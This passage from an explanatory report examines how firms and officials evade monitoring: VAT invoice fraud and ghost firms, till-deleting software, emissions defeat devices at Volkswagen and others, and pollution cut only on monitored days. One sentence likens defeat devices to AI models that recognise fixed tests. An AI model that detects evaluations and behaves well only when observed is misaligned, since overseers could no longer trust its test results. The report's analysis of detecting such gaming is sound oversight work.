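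This is the strongest evidence here that moving sales onto a recorded channel can raise declared income. It also fits the Uruguay arithmetic, because electronic sales rose roughly ten times as much in India, enough to exceed what some firms had been declaring. But demonetisation did serious economic damage. Brockmeyer and Sáenz Somarriba don't recommend it, and they warn that the upheaval makes its effect on tax compliance hard to isolate. Indians also went back to cash, which equalled 14.4 percent of GDP in the financial year 2020–21. That share has since fallen to about 11 percent, while UPI has grown.

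### Rules that governments withdrew

Users who dislike monitoring can also try to get the monitoring rules repealed. In January 2025 Brazil's tax authority extended an old reporting duty from banks to digital payment firms and card companies. These companies would have to report customers whose monthly totals passed 5,000 reais (about $800), or 15,000 for businesses. The rule covered money moving through Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, and a false rumour spread that the government was about to tax Pix. The new thresholds were higher than those banks had applied for years, so banks would have reported less about many of their customers than before.

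The government revoked the rule on 15 January, two weeks after it took effect. Newspapers reported that Brazilians had made fewer Pix payments in early January than in early December. The central bank attributed the drop to the season, and the two weeks after Christmas are a poor time to measure whether people are leaving Pix.

American sellers won a similar retreat without leaving payment networks. In 2021 Congress lowered the threshold at which the networks must report a seller's receipts from $20,000 to $600 a year and dropped the minimum number of transactions. The change would have produced tax forms for people who sold an old sofa online, and many worried that the IRS would treat money from friends as income. The IRS postponed the change repeatedly, and in July 2025 Congress restored both original minimums. Payment networks again have no federal duty to report a seller who makes 150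 sales worth $30,000. The reversal did not affect the reporting of card receipts, which never had a minimum.

Several African governments went further and taxed mobile money, which people send and receive through phone accounts. Uganda imposed a 1 percent tax on transactions in July 2018, then halved it and confined it to withdrawals that November after protests. Ghana introduced a 1.5 percent levy on electronic transfers in 2022, cut it to 1 percent the next year and abolished it in 2025. Such a tax gives even honest users a reason to prefer cash, so a drop in mobile payments after one is weak evidence of how people respond to monitoring alone.

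In August 2025, Brazil's tax authority reinstated the reporting rule, placing financial technology companies under the same reporting duties as banks. This followed police raids on a criminal network that had allegedly laundered money through such companies. The government presented the rule as a measure against organised crime, and this time did not withdraw it.

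## What happens to fraud when tax authorities see every invoice?

Karnataka's tax officials could see from UPI records that a vendor had received money, but not what the customer had bought. An invoice lists the goods, along with the seller, the buyer and the tax. Dozens of governments now collect invoices electronically, mainly to protect revenue from value-added tax (VAT), which more than 160 countries charge.

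### How value-added tax checks itself

Suppose a sawmill sells timber to a joiner, who makes a table and sells it to a shop, which sells it to a family. Each firm charges its customer value-added tax (VAT), subtracts the VAT it paid its own supplier and sends the difference to the tax authority.

| Firm | Price before VAT | VAT charged | VAT reclaimed | VAT sent to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
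| Sawmill | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Joiner | 250 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Shop | 400 | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The three payments add up to 80, which is 20 percent of the shop's price. The family bears the whole tax, because it pays 480 and can't reclaim anything.

The sawmill could save 8 in tax by declaring a sale of 60 instead of 100. But the joiner wants to declare the full 100, since that takes 20 off his tax bill, and the authority can see that the two reports differ. Brockmeyer, Mascagni and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Value-Added Tax Add Value?*, explain that these opposed interests should keep buyers and sellers from colluding. Third-party reporting makes wages hard to hide in the same way.

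The family has no tax bill to reduce, so it doesn't care whether the shop records the sale. The shop can sell the table for 460 in cash and declare neither the purchase nor the sale. The family saves 20, the shop makes an extra 10, and the authority loses the shop's 30. The authority still has the 50 that the sawmill and the joiner sent, but it would have lost all 80 under a sales tax that only shops paid.

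The check also fails when someone invents the transaction. Suppose the joiner pays 5 to a company with no timber and no staff, and receives an invoice for timber worth 100 plus 20 in VAT. He reclaims 20 that he never paid. The company may declare the sale, so that the reports match, and then vanish before its tax is due. *When Enforcement Goes Digital* (Waseem, 2025) concludes that comparing records automatically can only catch firms that misreport alone. Uncovering collusion or an invented company takes further work, such as an audit.

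### What an electronic invoice changes

Paper invoices contain the same information, but firms in Peru issued more than 300 million a year, far more than the tax authority could compare. Under e-invoicing, the seller's software sends each invoice in a standard format through a platform that the government designates. In some countries the platform has to clear an invoice before it is valid, while in others the authority only receives a copy. Some governments require only e-reporting, in which firms upload a list of their sales and purchases with each VAT return. Waseem counts more than 40 countries that have e-invoicing or plan to introduce it.

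Supplying this much detail is expensive for small firms. A survey in Pakistan found that the smallest firms spent more on preparing their VAT returns than they paid in VAT, and that more than three quarters of that cost came from e-reporting. Even an honest firm may therefore have a reason to avoid the system.

### Ecuador's notices

When Ecuadorian firms file for VAT, they list what they bought from each supplier, so the tax authority can add up what a firm's customers say they paid it. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) checked the corporate income tax returns of about 88,500 companies against such totals and against card, bank and customs records. In 24 percent of the returns, the company declared less revenue than others had reported.

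In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices about these gaps and asked the companies to correct old returns. Only 11 to 19 percent did so, depending on the tax year. Some emails never arrived, but companies could also ignore them fairly safely, because Ecuadorian law allowed prosecution only if the authority had delivered a written notice in person.

Companies that did raise their declared revenue admitted to little more than the authority already knew. They added 93 cents of revenue for each missing dollar when the notice stated the missing amount, but only 36 cents when it didn't. They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. A company told that $100,000 of revenue was missing would typically declare another $93,000 in revenue and about $89,000 in costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit to tax.

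Some of those costs may have been genuine, as with the American sole proprietors who offset their card receipts. A company that wants to look small has reason to hide costs as well as sales, and 26 percent of returns declared lower costs than third parties had reported. But the companies most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which a tax authority would struggle to verify without an audit. If they had just forgotten some of their trade, the profit margin on the added business would probably have been related to the margin they first declared, but it was not. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, though companies that received no notice rarely amended old returns.

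### Companies that sell only invoices

A false cost is more convincing with an invoice, so some companies exist to sell false invoices. Ecuador's tax authority calls them "ghost firms", and other countries call them invoice mills or missing traders. In 2016 the authority searched for companies that had declared little or no income even though others claimed to have bought a great deal from them. It tried to contact each one, published the names of those it couldn't find and gave them a chance to prove that they existed. It classified the 811 that didn't as ghost firms.

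*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) traced the customers of ghost firms. In 2015, about 5 percent of firms claimed purchases from a ghost firm, and these made up on average 14 percent of all the purchases they claimed. The customers' median revenue was $568,000, about five times that of other firms, and their owners tended to have high incomes.

The false invoices clustered in December, when a firm knows how much profit it wants to hide, and an unusual number were for round amounts. Many were for slightly less than $5,000, the amount above which firms must pay through the financial system. Staying below that threshold is a form of structuring, because a larger invoice would have required a traceable account and a real payment. The payment rule did not stop the fraud, but it limited the size of most false invoices and left a pattern that investigators can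 look for.

Pursuing ghost firms themselves is often futile because the registered owner may be dead or a victim of identity theft, and a new firm can open as quickly as an old one closes. Front companies that buy AI chips for hidden customers are disposable in the same way. Ecuador therefore wrote to 1,589 of the ghost firms' corporate customers and told them to remove the false purchases from their tax returns. Only about a quarter of the notices led a company to reduce the costs it had claimed, but those companies declared another $20.6 million in tax.

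For each dollar that the authority challenged, the companies that responded cut their total reported costs by 72 cents. In the earlier campaign, a dollar of missing revenue had added only about 4 cents to taxable profit, probably because companies could offset the extra revenue with costs that nobody else had reported. To offset a cut in costs, they would have had to report less revenue, which their customers' records would have contradicted. The figure is 72 cents and not a full dollar because some companies claimed more for labour, inventory and finance. The authority had chosen companies with large purchases from ghost firms, so a wider campaign would probably raise less per notice. Ghost firms may also learn to close sooner.

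In Pakistan, exporters are among the main customers of invoice mills, which sell false invoices. Exporters charge no VAT but can reclaim what they paid their suppliers, so a false invoice can produce a cash refund from the government. *Overclaimed refunds, undeclared sales, and invoice mills* (Waseem 2023) uses a large cut in the VAT rate on five Pakistani industries to measure evasion. A false invoice loses its value when there is no tax to reclaim, so a drop in claims can show how much firms were overclaiming before. The paper estimates that evasion cost between 31 and 46 percent of potential revenue in those industries.

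Delhi has had a similar problem for years. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites media estimates that bogus firms cost the territory about $300 million a year. India has since introduced e-invoicing, but bogus firms still operate. Moneylife's *Rs645 Crore GST ITC Scam* (2025) describes a network of 229 dummy firms that allegedly generated 6.45 billion rupees of false tax credits. In April 2026 officials announced an arrest over 3.97 billion rupees of allegedly bogus invoices, according to The Week's *Fake invoices of around ₹400 crore for ₹60 crore input tax credit* (2026).

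### Sales that disappear from the till

A shop can also reduce its VAT by hiding sales. Some shops enter a sale in the till, give the customer a correct receipt and later use software to delete the record. This software is called a "zapper" if it is a separate program and "phantomware" if it is a hidden function in the till's own software.

Many governments have responded with electronic fiscal devices, which are tills or attachments that record each sale and transmit it to the tax authority. Results vary widely across the studies Waseem reviews. One study attributes a 48 percent rise in VAT revenue in Ethiopia to sales machines. An evaluation in Rwanda found a rise of only 5.4 percent, and there was no sustained increase in Kenya, which adopted the devices in 2005. Many sellers avoided using the machines or did not issue receipts, and officials rarely compared the data with tax returns.

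A secure till protects only the sales that someone enters. Surprise inspections in Tanzania raised recorded daily sales by about 2 percent, mostly at larger firms, while an information campaign without inspections had no effect. Tax offices in Shenzhen and Beijing are testing invoices on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The ledger could stop a shop from deleting a recorded sale, but it can't ensure that the original entry was true.

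### Peru's gains

Some of the best evidence that e-invoicing works comes from Peru, which introduced it in stages from 2014. *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) used the staged rollout to compare firms that had to adopt e-invoicing with similar firms whose deadlines were still to come. Its main sample of about 53,000 firms accounted for 85 percent of the VAT that Peru collected domestically.

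In the first year, the requirement raised reported sales by 7.4 percent, reported purchases by 5.5 percent, and the VAT that firms owed on their new transactions by 8.2 percent. The effects came mainly from smaller firms and grew over time, with reported sales about 15 percent higher in the fourth quarter after the deadline. Peru's tax authority had not significantly changed how it chose firms to audit, so firms probably reported more because they were more afraid of being caught. Employment rose by 1.6 percent, which suggests some of the growth in sales may have been real.

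Many firms used VAT credits from earlier years to pay the new liabilities, so the government did not receive all of this money at once. In a rough calculation, Bellon and colleagues find that VAT obligations rose by 6.7 percent overall while payments fell by 3.1 percent. But by the fourth quarter, the average firm's payments were 13 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

These estimates leave out more than 7,000 firms that auditors had previously caught in fraudulent transactions. At most 20 percent of those firms adopted e-invoicing, and a very large number closed after the government announced the requirement. Firms in trades with poor compliance, such as construction, were also more likely to close. If a closed firm was an invoice mill, its closure was a success unless the same people opened another. The Peruvian results therefore provide good evidence about ordinary firms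 that under-report, but little evidence about organised invoice fraud.

### Kenya's eight years of matched records

*Revenue consequences of VAT misreporting in Kenya* (Otindo, Muguchu and Sørensen, 2026) covers Kenya's whole VAT system from 2016 to 2023. It compares sellers' reports with buyers' reports, month by month, for 63.4 million pairs of entries. In early 2016, sellers declared over 10 billion shillings (about $100 million) less VAT each month than buyers claimed to have paid them. By the end of 2023, sellers declared slightly more than buyers claimed.

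Kenya changed the system several times over this period. In 2018 it introduced software that compared buyers' and sellers' reports and automatically refused claims that didn't match. The software rejected claims over small rounding differences, and the tax authority withdrew it within months after complaints. Kenya introduced electronic invoices in 2021, and in 2023 it began extending them to every business through free-standing software. The share of transactions that both sides reported rose from 17 percent in 2016 to 36 percent in 2020 and 44 percent in 2023. The study does not estimate how much each reform contributed, but e-invoicing can't explain the whole increase, because most of it came before 2021.

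The gap can be zero even when some reports are wrong, because over-reporting by some firms cancels under-reporting by others. Otindo and colleagues therefore also estimate what each firm would have owed if it had reported correctly. Firms declared about half of that amount in 2016 and just over 80 percent by the end of 2023, which left almost a fifth undeclared.

Part of the improvement may also be clerical. Some sellers pay the right tax but declare their sales as a single total, without listing the buyers, so their transactions look unreported in the matched data. When they start listing each buyer, the mismatch disappears but the government collects no more tax. That might help explain why Kenya's VAT revenue stayed at around 4 percent of GDP while misreporting fell sharply, although exemptions and reduced rates also hold revenue down. The comparison also can't detect a false invoice that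 both sides declare, so it counts such invoices as accurate.

### Refusing a claim before paying it

The effect of checking invoices depends heavily on whether the tax authority can act on the results, as Pakistan's experience shows. From 2008, the country's tax authority had software that checked invoices against other records and looked back along the chain of suppliers for signs of fraud. The authority could use the results to refuse refunds, which mostly went to exporters. But it had no legal power to use them against firms that sold at home and used false purchases to reduce their VAT bills rather than claim refunds. Those firms also had little to fear from an audit, because the authority might recover as little as 2 percent of the tax that auditors identified.

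In July 2013 a change in the law let the authority refuse these firms' claims too. In *Using Computerized Information to Enforce VAT*, Shah (2023) compared them with exporters, who already faced the same checks, and found that the domestic firms' claims fell by half. About 10 percent of the domestic firms were fake. Shah estimates that net VAT revenue rose by at least 10 percent nationally. Some firms may have given up genuine claims that they could not easily prove, so the drop may not all have been fraud. The authority already had the information, but the new law let it refuse a suspicious claim immediately instead of trying to recover the money years later.

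Better detection had much less effect in an Indian state where researchers trained a machine-learning model to find bogus firms. The model identified them accurately, as inspectors confirmed in the field. Yet *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) found no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax, partly because the model fitted poorly into the department's existing procedures. In Rwanda, according to research that Waseem summarises, e-invoicing alone had a modest effect, but combined with audits it raised VAT payments by an average of about $32,000 per firm.

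Even when a tax authority acts, firms may change what they misreport. In April 2022 Uganda required about 5,000 larger firms to connect their accounting systems directly to the tax authority. *The panopticon taxman* (Lees, Jouste and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these firms cut their reported purchases by 43 percent and that the VAT they declared as due rose by nearly 150 percent. But they also cut their reported sales by 39 percent. Their businesses did not seem to have shrunk, since neither their employment nor the revenue on their income tax returns fell in the same way, according to ICTD, a tax research centre. The researchers conclude that firms started hiding sales when they could no longer inflate their purchases.

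In Peru, by contrast, reported sales and purchases both rose, probably because small firms had been leaving some of both unreported. In Uganda, inflated purchases had been a bigger part of the problem. The same technology can therefore raise or lower reported purchases, and neither change alone proves that firms have become more honest.

### New rules in Uganda and the European Union

Uganda has continued to expand its electronic invoicing system. In August 2026 the tax authority reminded businesses in certain sectors that they must issue electronic invoices and receipts, as VAT-registered firms already had to, according to Thomson Reuters. The requirement had officially applied to these sectors since July 2025. It could let the authority see more sales to consumers, but consumers still have no tax to reclaim and little reason to insist on a receipt.

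The European Union adopted its VAT in the Digital Age rules in March 2025. From July 2030, firms that sell to businesses in other member states must issue electronic invoices and report the details digitally. Countries with their own domestic reporting systems have until 2035 to align them with the EU's.

The cross-border rules are partly a response to "carousel" fraud, in which a trader buys goods from another member state free of VAT, sells them at home with VAT added and disappears with the tax. The same goods may cross the border repeatedly. Authorities have relied on periodic summaries of cross-border sales, which can arrive after the trader has gone. Faster reports will give authorities a better chance of spotting the trader in time, but they will still have to stop the next false VAT claim before paying it.

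## How did engines and factories pass inspection while breaking the limits?

Environmental regulators can measure pollution directly, whereas tax authorities rely on invoices, which only describe sales. That advantage is limited because no regulator can measure every exhaust pipe all the time. Regulators instead test a few vehicles of each model in a laboratory and sample the air in some places on some days. Several engine makers, and probably some local governments, have appeared clean during measurements and polluted more at other times.

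### A test on rollers

In a standard emissions test, a technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a drive cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Every model follows the same cycle so that regulators can compare results. Regulators publish the cycle because manufacturers need it to design engines and run their own tests.

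The software that controls a modern engine tracks speed, temperature and other conditions. If a car's speed follows the published test cycle for several minutes, the car is almost certainly in a laboratory, and the software can turn the emission controls fully on, then turn them down on the road. Any fixed test that the tested party can study in advance has this weakness, including many tests of AI models.

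Manufacturers have reasons to weaken emission controls, because removing nitrogen oxides (NOx), the gases that help form smog, can use more fuel and wear out parts. Weakening the controls is also sometimes legal. *Hearing on "Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations"* (2015), a House Committee on Energy and Commerce briefing for members of the US Congress, explains that American rules define a defeat device as any feature that weakens the controls in normal driving, with exceptions such as when a feature is needed to prevent engine damage. Manufacturers must list every feature that adjusts the controls and explain why it is not a defeat device.

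The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces these rules, therefore depends on manufacturers to describe their software honestly. A high reading on the road doesn't prove that they lied, because the cause may be a fault, a steep hill or a permitted exception.

### Truck engines in the 1990s

American regulators had accused other companies of this before Volkswagen. In 1995 General Motors paid $45 million to settle charges over 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on. Honda and Ford settled similar cases in 1998, and that October the government reached agreements with seven makers of heavy diesel engines that together held 95 percent of the American market.

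The diesel engines met the limits on a 20-minute test. Truckinginfo's *Judge Approves Emissions Settlement* explains that the test imitated stop-and-go city driving, and that the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode on the highway. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) states that they emitted up to three times the permitted NOx there. The department estimated that the makers had sold 1.3 million of these engines, and that their excess emissions in 1998 alone came to 6 percent of all NOx from American cars, trucks and industry. Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* reported that the makers settled but denied breaking the law.

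The companies agreed to spend over $1 billion, mostly on cleaner engines, repairs and new tests. Only $83.4 million of that was a civil penalty, about $64 per engine. In Allingham and Sandmo's terms, the expected fine was small unless a maker thought detection very likely. The EPA had discovered the problem only in 1997, when it tested one company's engine.

The settlements also helped produce the equipment that later exposed Volkswagen. To meet their obligations, the makers hired West Virginia University to assess the available technology and propose a mobile system that could measure a truck's emissions as it drove. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) describes the emission standards for trucks in use as another result of the settlements. Kappanna was one of the researchers who tested the Volkswagens.

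### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the Volkswagen study for an unrelated reason. Diesel cars in Europe were emitting more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, the ICCT wanted to use diesel cars built for the stricter American limits to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The study cost less than $70,000.

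For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one of the cars almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. One car exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed. The third car, from another manufacturer, stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

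The same two Volkswagens then passed a laboratory test on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.043. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. The laboratory test includes a cold start, when engines usually pollute more, while the road tests began with warm engines. This difference should have led to lower emissions on the road.

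None of this proved that Volkswagen had cheated. Road emissions also depend on hills, traffic and driving style, and one of the Volkswagens met the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. But the third car showed that a diesel could come close to the limit on most roads, and the Volkswagens' emission controls had worked in the laboratory.

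### Sixteen months of questions

The researchers submitted their report in May 2014. The two regulators began to investigate, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software change. When California tested repaired cars the following spring, their emissions had improved only slightly.

The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for new American emissions limits in 2006. They concluded that a car that met the limits wouldn't attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles used in testing and switched the car to a cleaner mode. When some parts began to fail in about 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in that mode. In 2014 they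 changed the software to start the car in road mode and added a check on the steering wheel angle to help identify a test.

Volkswagen delivered this refinement to cars already on the road as a software update. Its employees told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions, but it turned the controls down sooner. A regulator that accepts a repair without testing it may therefore be approving a more effective cheat.

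The regulators finally obtained an admission by threatening to block future sales. No carmaker can sell a new model in the United States without an EPA certificate. In August 2015 the EPA and California said they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company had explained the excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. The power to refuse in advance had also helped Pakistan's tax authority. But Volkswagen had already been selling cars with the device for years. It turned out to be in about 590,000 American cars, some of which had emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

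In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It paid another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion had dealt with the cars and the environmental harm. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

Members of Congress asked why a small university study had found what the EPA had missed. Lincoln Daily News (2015) reported that EPA official Christopher Grundler refused to blame the agency's budget. The software was written to pass the test the agency had been running, so running that test more often would not have helped.

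### Cummins and Hino

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers that it would also test cars on non-standard driving cycles. These cycles still had to reflect normal driving, but software written to recognise the official cycle would no longer detect every test.

The new approach led to a case against the engine maker Cummins. According to EPA's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees* (2024), the agency's laboratory found defeat devices in Ram pickup trucks with Cummins engines. More than 630,000 trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 allegedly had them. Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, and to repair the trucks, which involves only new software.

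Hino Motors, a truck maker owned by Toyota, gave the EPA misleading, incomplete or invented test data for more than a decade, according to EPA's *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*. This is false input, a cruder method in which the engine does not have to recognise a test because the manufacturer makes up the result. In March 2025 a judge accepted Hino's guilty plea. The sentence included a fine of $521.76 million, a forfeiture judgment of $1.087 billion and a five-year ban on importing its diesel engines, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota's Hino Motors Pleads Guilty to US Emissions Fraud, Fined $1.6B* (2025).

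| Case | Vehicles or engines | Total value of settlements | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1995 | 500,000 | $45 million | $90 |
| Seven diesel engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $1.04 billion | $800 |
| Volkswagen, 2016–17 | 590,000 | $20 billion | $34,000 |
| Cummins, 2024 | 630,000 | $2 billion | $3,200 |
| Hino, 2025 | 111,000 | $1.6 billion | $14,500 |

These totals include repairs and environmental projects as well as penalties, and they are not adjusted for inflation. Even so, cheating has become far more expensive for companies that get caught. It is too early to tell how much this deters others. The conduct at Cummins and Hino began before anyone knew what Volkswagen would pay, but it continued to model year 2019, well after the Volkswagen settlements.

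### Measuring emissions on the road

Portable equipment makes a defeat device much harder to hide, because it measures emissions while the car is driven on the road. The EPA's settlement with Volkswagen required the company to test its cars with the same type of equipment that had exposed it. But a road test is less repeatable than a laboratory test. On the long drive between California and Washington, the Volkswagen averaged 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A regulator that wants to punish a single bad result has to allow for that variation, and a generous allowance lets some dirty cars through.

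Europe had been working on an on-road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) gathered measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips totalling 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from members of the group that was drafting the new test. From September 2017 the European Union required new types of car to pass an on-road test as well as the laboratory test, and at first it allowed them to emit about twice the laboratory limit for NOx on the road. Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower NOx emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rule than from those approved just before it.

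The American evidence on real-world improvement is less direct. In 1998 the Justice Department forecast that the settlements would cut NOx from diesel engines by a third by 2003. The Volkswagen repairs took years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* shows that regulators approved the first modification in January 2017 and were still approving others in July 2018. They also rejected one proposal, for Passats with manual gearboxes.

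### Owners who remove the controls

Even when a manufacturer follows the rules, an owner can later remove the emissions controls. Some owners of diesel pickups take out the filters and catalysts and install software that stops the engine from reporting a fault. They may want more power or better fuel economy, or to avoid an expensive repair. In 2020 the EPA estimated that owners had done this to more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, almost as many vehicles as Volkswagen sold with defeat devices in the United States.

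The EPA based its estimate on investigations of companies that sell the parts, so the estimate could miss trucks modified by other means. ICCT (2020) listed the extent of tampering among the questions that better roadside data could help answer. Roadside instruments measure the exhaust of passing vehicles without relying on what the maker or owner has declared.

Half a million owners are much harder to pursue than one manufacturer, so American enforcement has concentrated on the firms that make, sell and install the parts. In 2015 the maximum civil penalty was $3,750 for each part, a tenth of the maximum for each uncertified new vehicle. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems. Tampering remains illegal and the government can still bring civil cases, but sellers now have little reason to fear prison.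 Fines alone may not deter a small firm, which may treat them as a business cost or close before paying.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Factories and traffic also pollute more when nobody is measuring, according to research on American air monitors. The EPA requires counties to keep fine-particle pollution below national limits. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that somebody has to replace and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites sample only one day in six and publishes the dates a year ahead.

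Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days in between. Satellites estimate particle pollution from the way it scatters and absorbs sunlight, so they can measure it even when ground monitors are off. From 2001 to 2013, particle pollution near 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays.

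Weather and the working week don't follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain the gap. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to care about the schedule, either because monitors ran every day or because they followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to the rest of the week.

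A difference of 1.6 percent would rarely decide whether a county met the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. But the gap exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's particle level had been above that limit. If a county's pollution averages 15.5 on unmonitored days and is 7 percent lower on monitored ones, its official average is about 14.4, which is within the limit. Compliance is judged on a three-year average, so a gap that lasted only a few months would have a smaller effect.

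Zou doubts that factories coordinated the cuts themselves, because they seldom see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them, and they lose out if their county fails, because new factories there face stricter rules and the EPA can block highway funding. When they expect bad air, they also issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. Across 346 cities and other areas, a warning was 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. But the schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can't explain much of the gap. Counties with many makers of wood products were more likely to have large gaps, perhaps because these plants often run below capacity and can cut production for a day.

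### Monitors that stop before bad air arrives

Polluters can't wait for an unmonitored day when a monitor runs every day, but somebody can still switch it off. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. During that time, a pollution monitor on a fire station roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault.

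Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether that monitor tended to stop on days when officials expected bad air, which they identified from the city's own pollution alerts. The monitor normally recorded data on 88 percent of days, but that rate was a third lower on days with an alert. To see whether chance could explain the pattern, they assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4 percent of these trials produced a difference as large as the real one over the week around an alert.

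They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance alone. But there were more strong results than expected by chance, and they clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. The test did not use location, so the clusters suggest decisions by state or local agencies. A monitor was also 64 percent more likely to show the pattern if its county was already breaking a national limit.

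EPA staff suggested an innocent explanation to Mu and colleagues. Agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of high pollution. The researchers replied that such maintenance, if it happened, had caused the monitors to miss the peaks. The data can't establish anyone's motive, but the official average is too low either way.

These gaps have little consequence for an agency, because a monitor can typically miss a quarter of its required readings in each three-month period and the EPA leaves the missing days out of the average. Mu and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with estimates from nearby monitors. When they did this for the suspicious monitors, the estimated particle levels exceeded the value of the annual limit on 23 percent of the missing days. The method worked for fewer than two fifths of all missing readings because the other monitors had no neighbour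 close enough. Satellites might cover some of the rest.

### When the instrument is accurate

Tampering with a sensor is different from behaving well only while it is on. The air near Zou's monitors was slightly cleaner every sixth day, and the monitors recorded this correctly. California's laboratory also measured the Volkswagens accurately, but neither set of readings represented pollution at other times. Tampering changes the record without reducing pollution. That may have happened in China, where reported particle pollution fell by 6 percent after cities gave contracts to the firms that ran their monitors, while satellite readings did not change, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026).

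Seals, cameras and encrypted records can protect a sensor from tampering, but they would not have caught Volkswagen. A regulator that suspects a company of complying only when observed has to measure at times the company can't predict, or so often that the company saves nothing by complying only during measurements. Zou found that the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3 percent around monitors that sampled every third day, too small to distinguish from zero. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a monitoring site cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled every sixth day and $41,000 if it sampled daily.

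## Where does trading go when exchanges are closely watched?

A stock exchange continuously displays the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell a share, and how many shares they want to trade. This helps investors judge a fair price, but it can be costly for anyone with a large order. If a pension fund offers a million shares on an exchange, other traders may expect the price to fall and sell before the fund can. Many investors therefore trade elsewhere, most of them lawfully.

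### Public quotes and dark pools

Suppose the highest offer to buy a share on an exchange is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.04. To trade immediately, a buyer must pay $10.04 and a seller must accept $10.00. A dark pool is a trading venue that hides orders until they trade. It usually matches buyers and sellers at the midpoint of the public prices, here $10.02, so each side does 2 cents better than on the exchange. However, a match may take a long time or never happen.

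Dark pools take their prices from the exchanges, so regulators worry that public prices will become less reliable if too many orders leave. The evidence is mixed. *Quasi-Dark Trading* (Johann, Putniņš and colleagues, 2019) cites Australian research which found that moderate dark trading made prices more accurate but did harm once it passed 10 percent of total volume.

About half of US share trading now happens off exchanges. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) put the proportion at 50.1 percent in July 2026, and Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) reported a further rise of 0.39 percentage points in August. Off-exchange trading had overtaken exchange trading in 2025, but Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026) described a move back towards exchanges in early 2026.

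Dark pools account for only part of off-exchange trading. They handled 17.74 percent of US volume in 2025, while all off-exchange trading made up 50.61 percent, according to Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light* (2026). Much of the rest comes from small investors, whose brokers send their orders to wholesalers, dealers that fill the orders themselves. Brokers arrange other off-exchange trades by hand, and some trades take place at the exchange's closing price.

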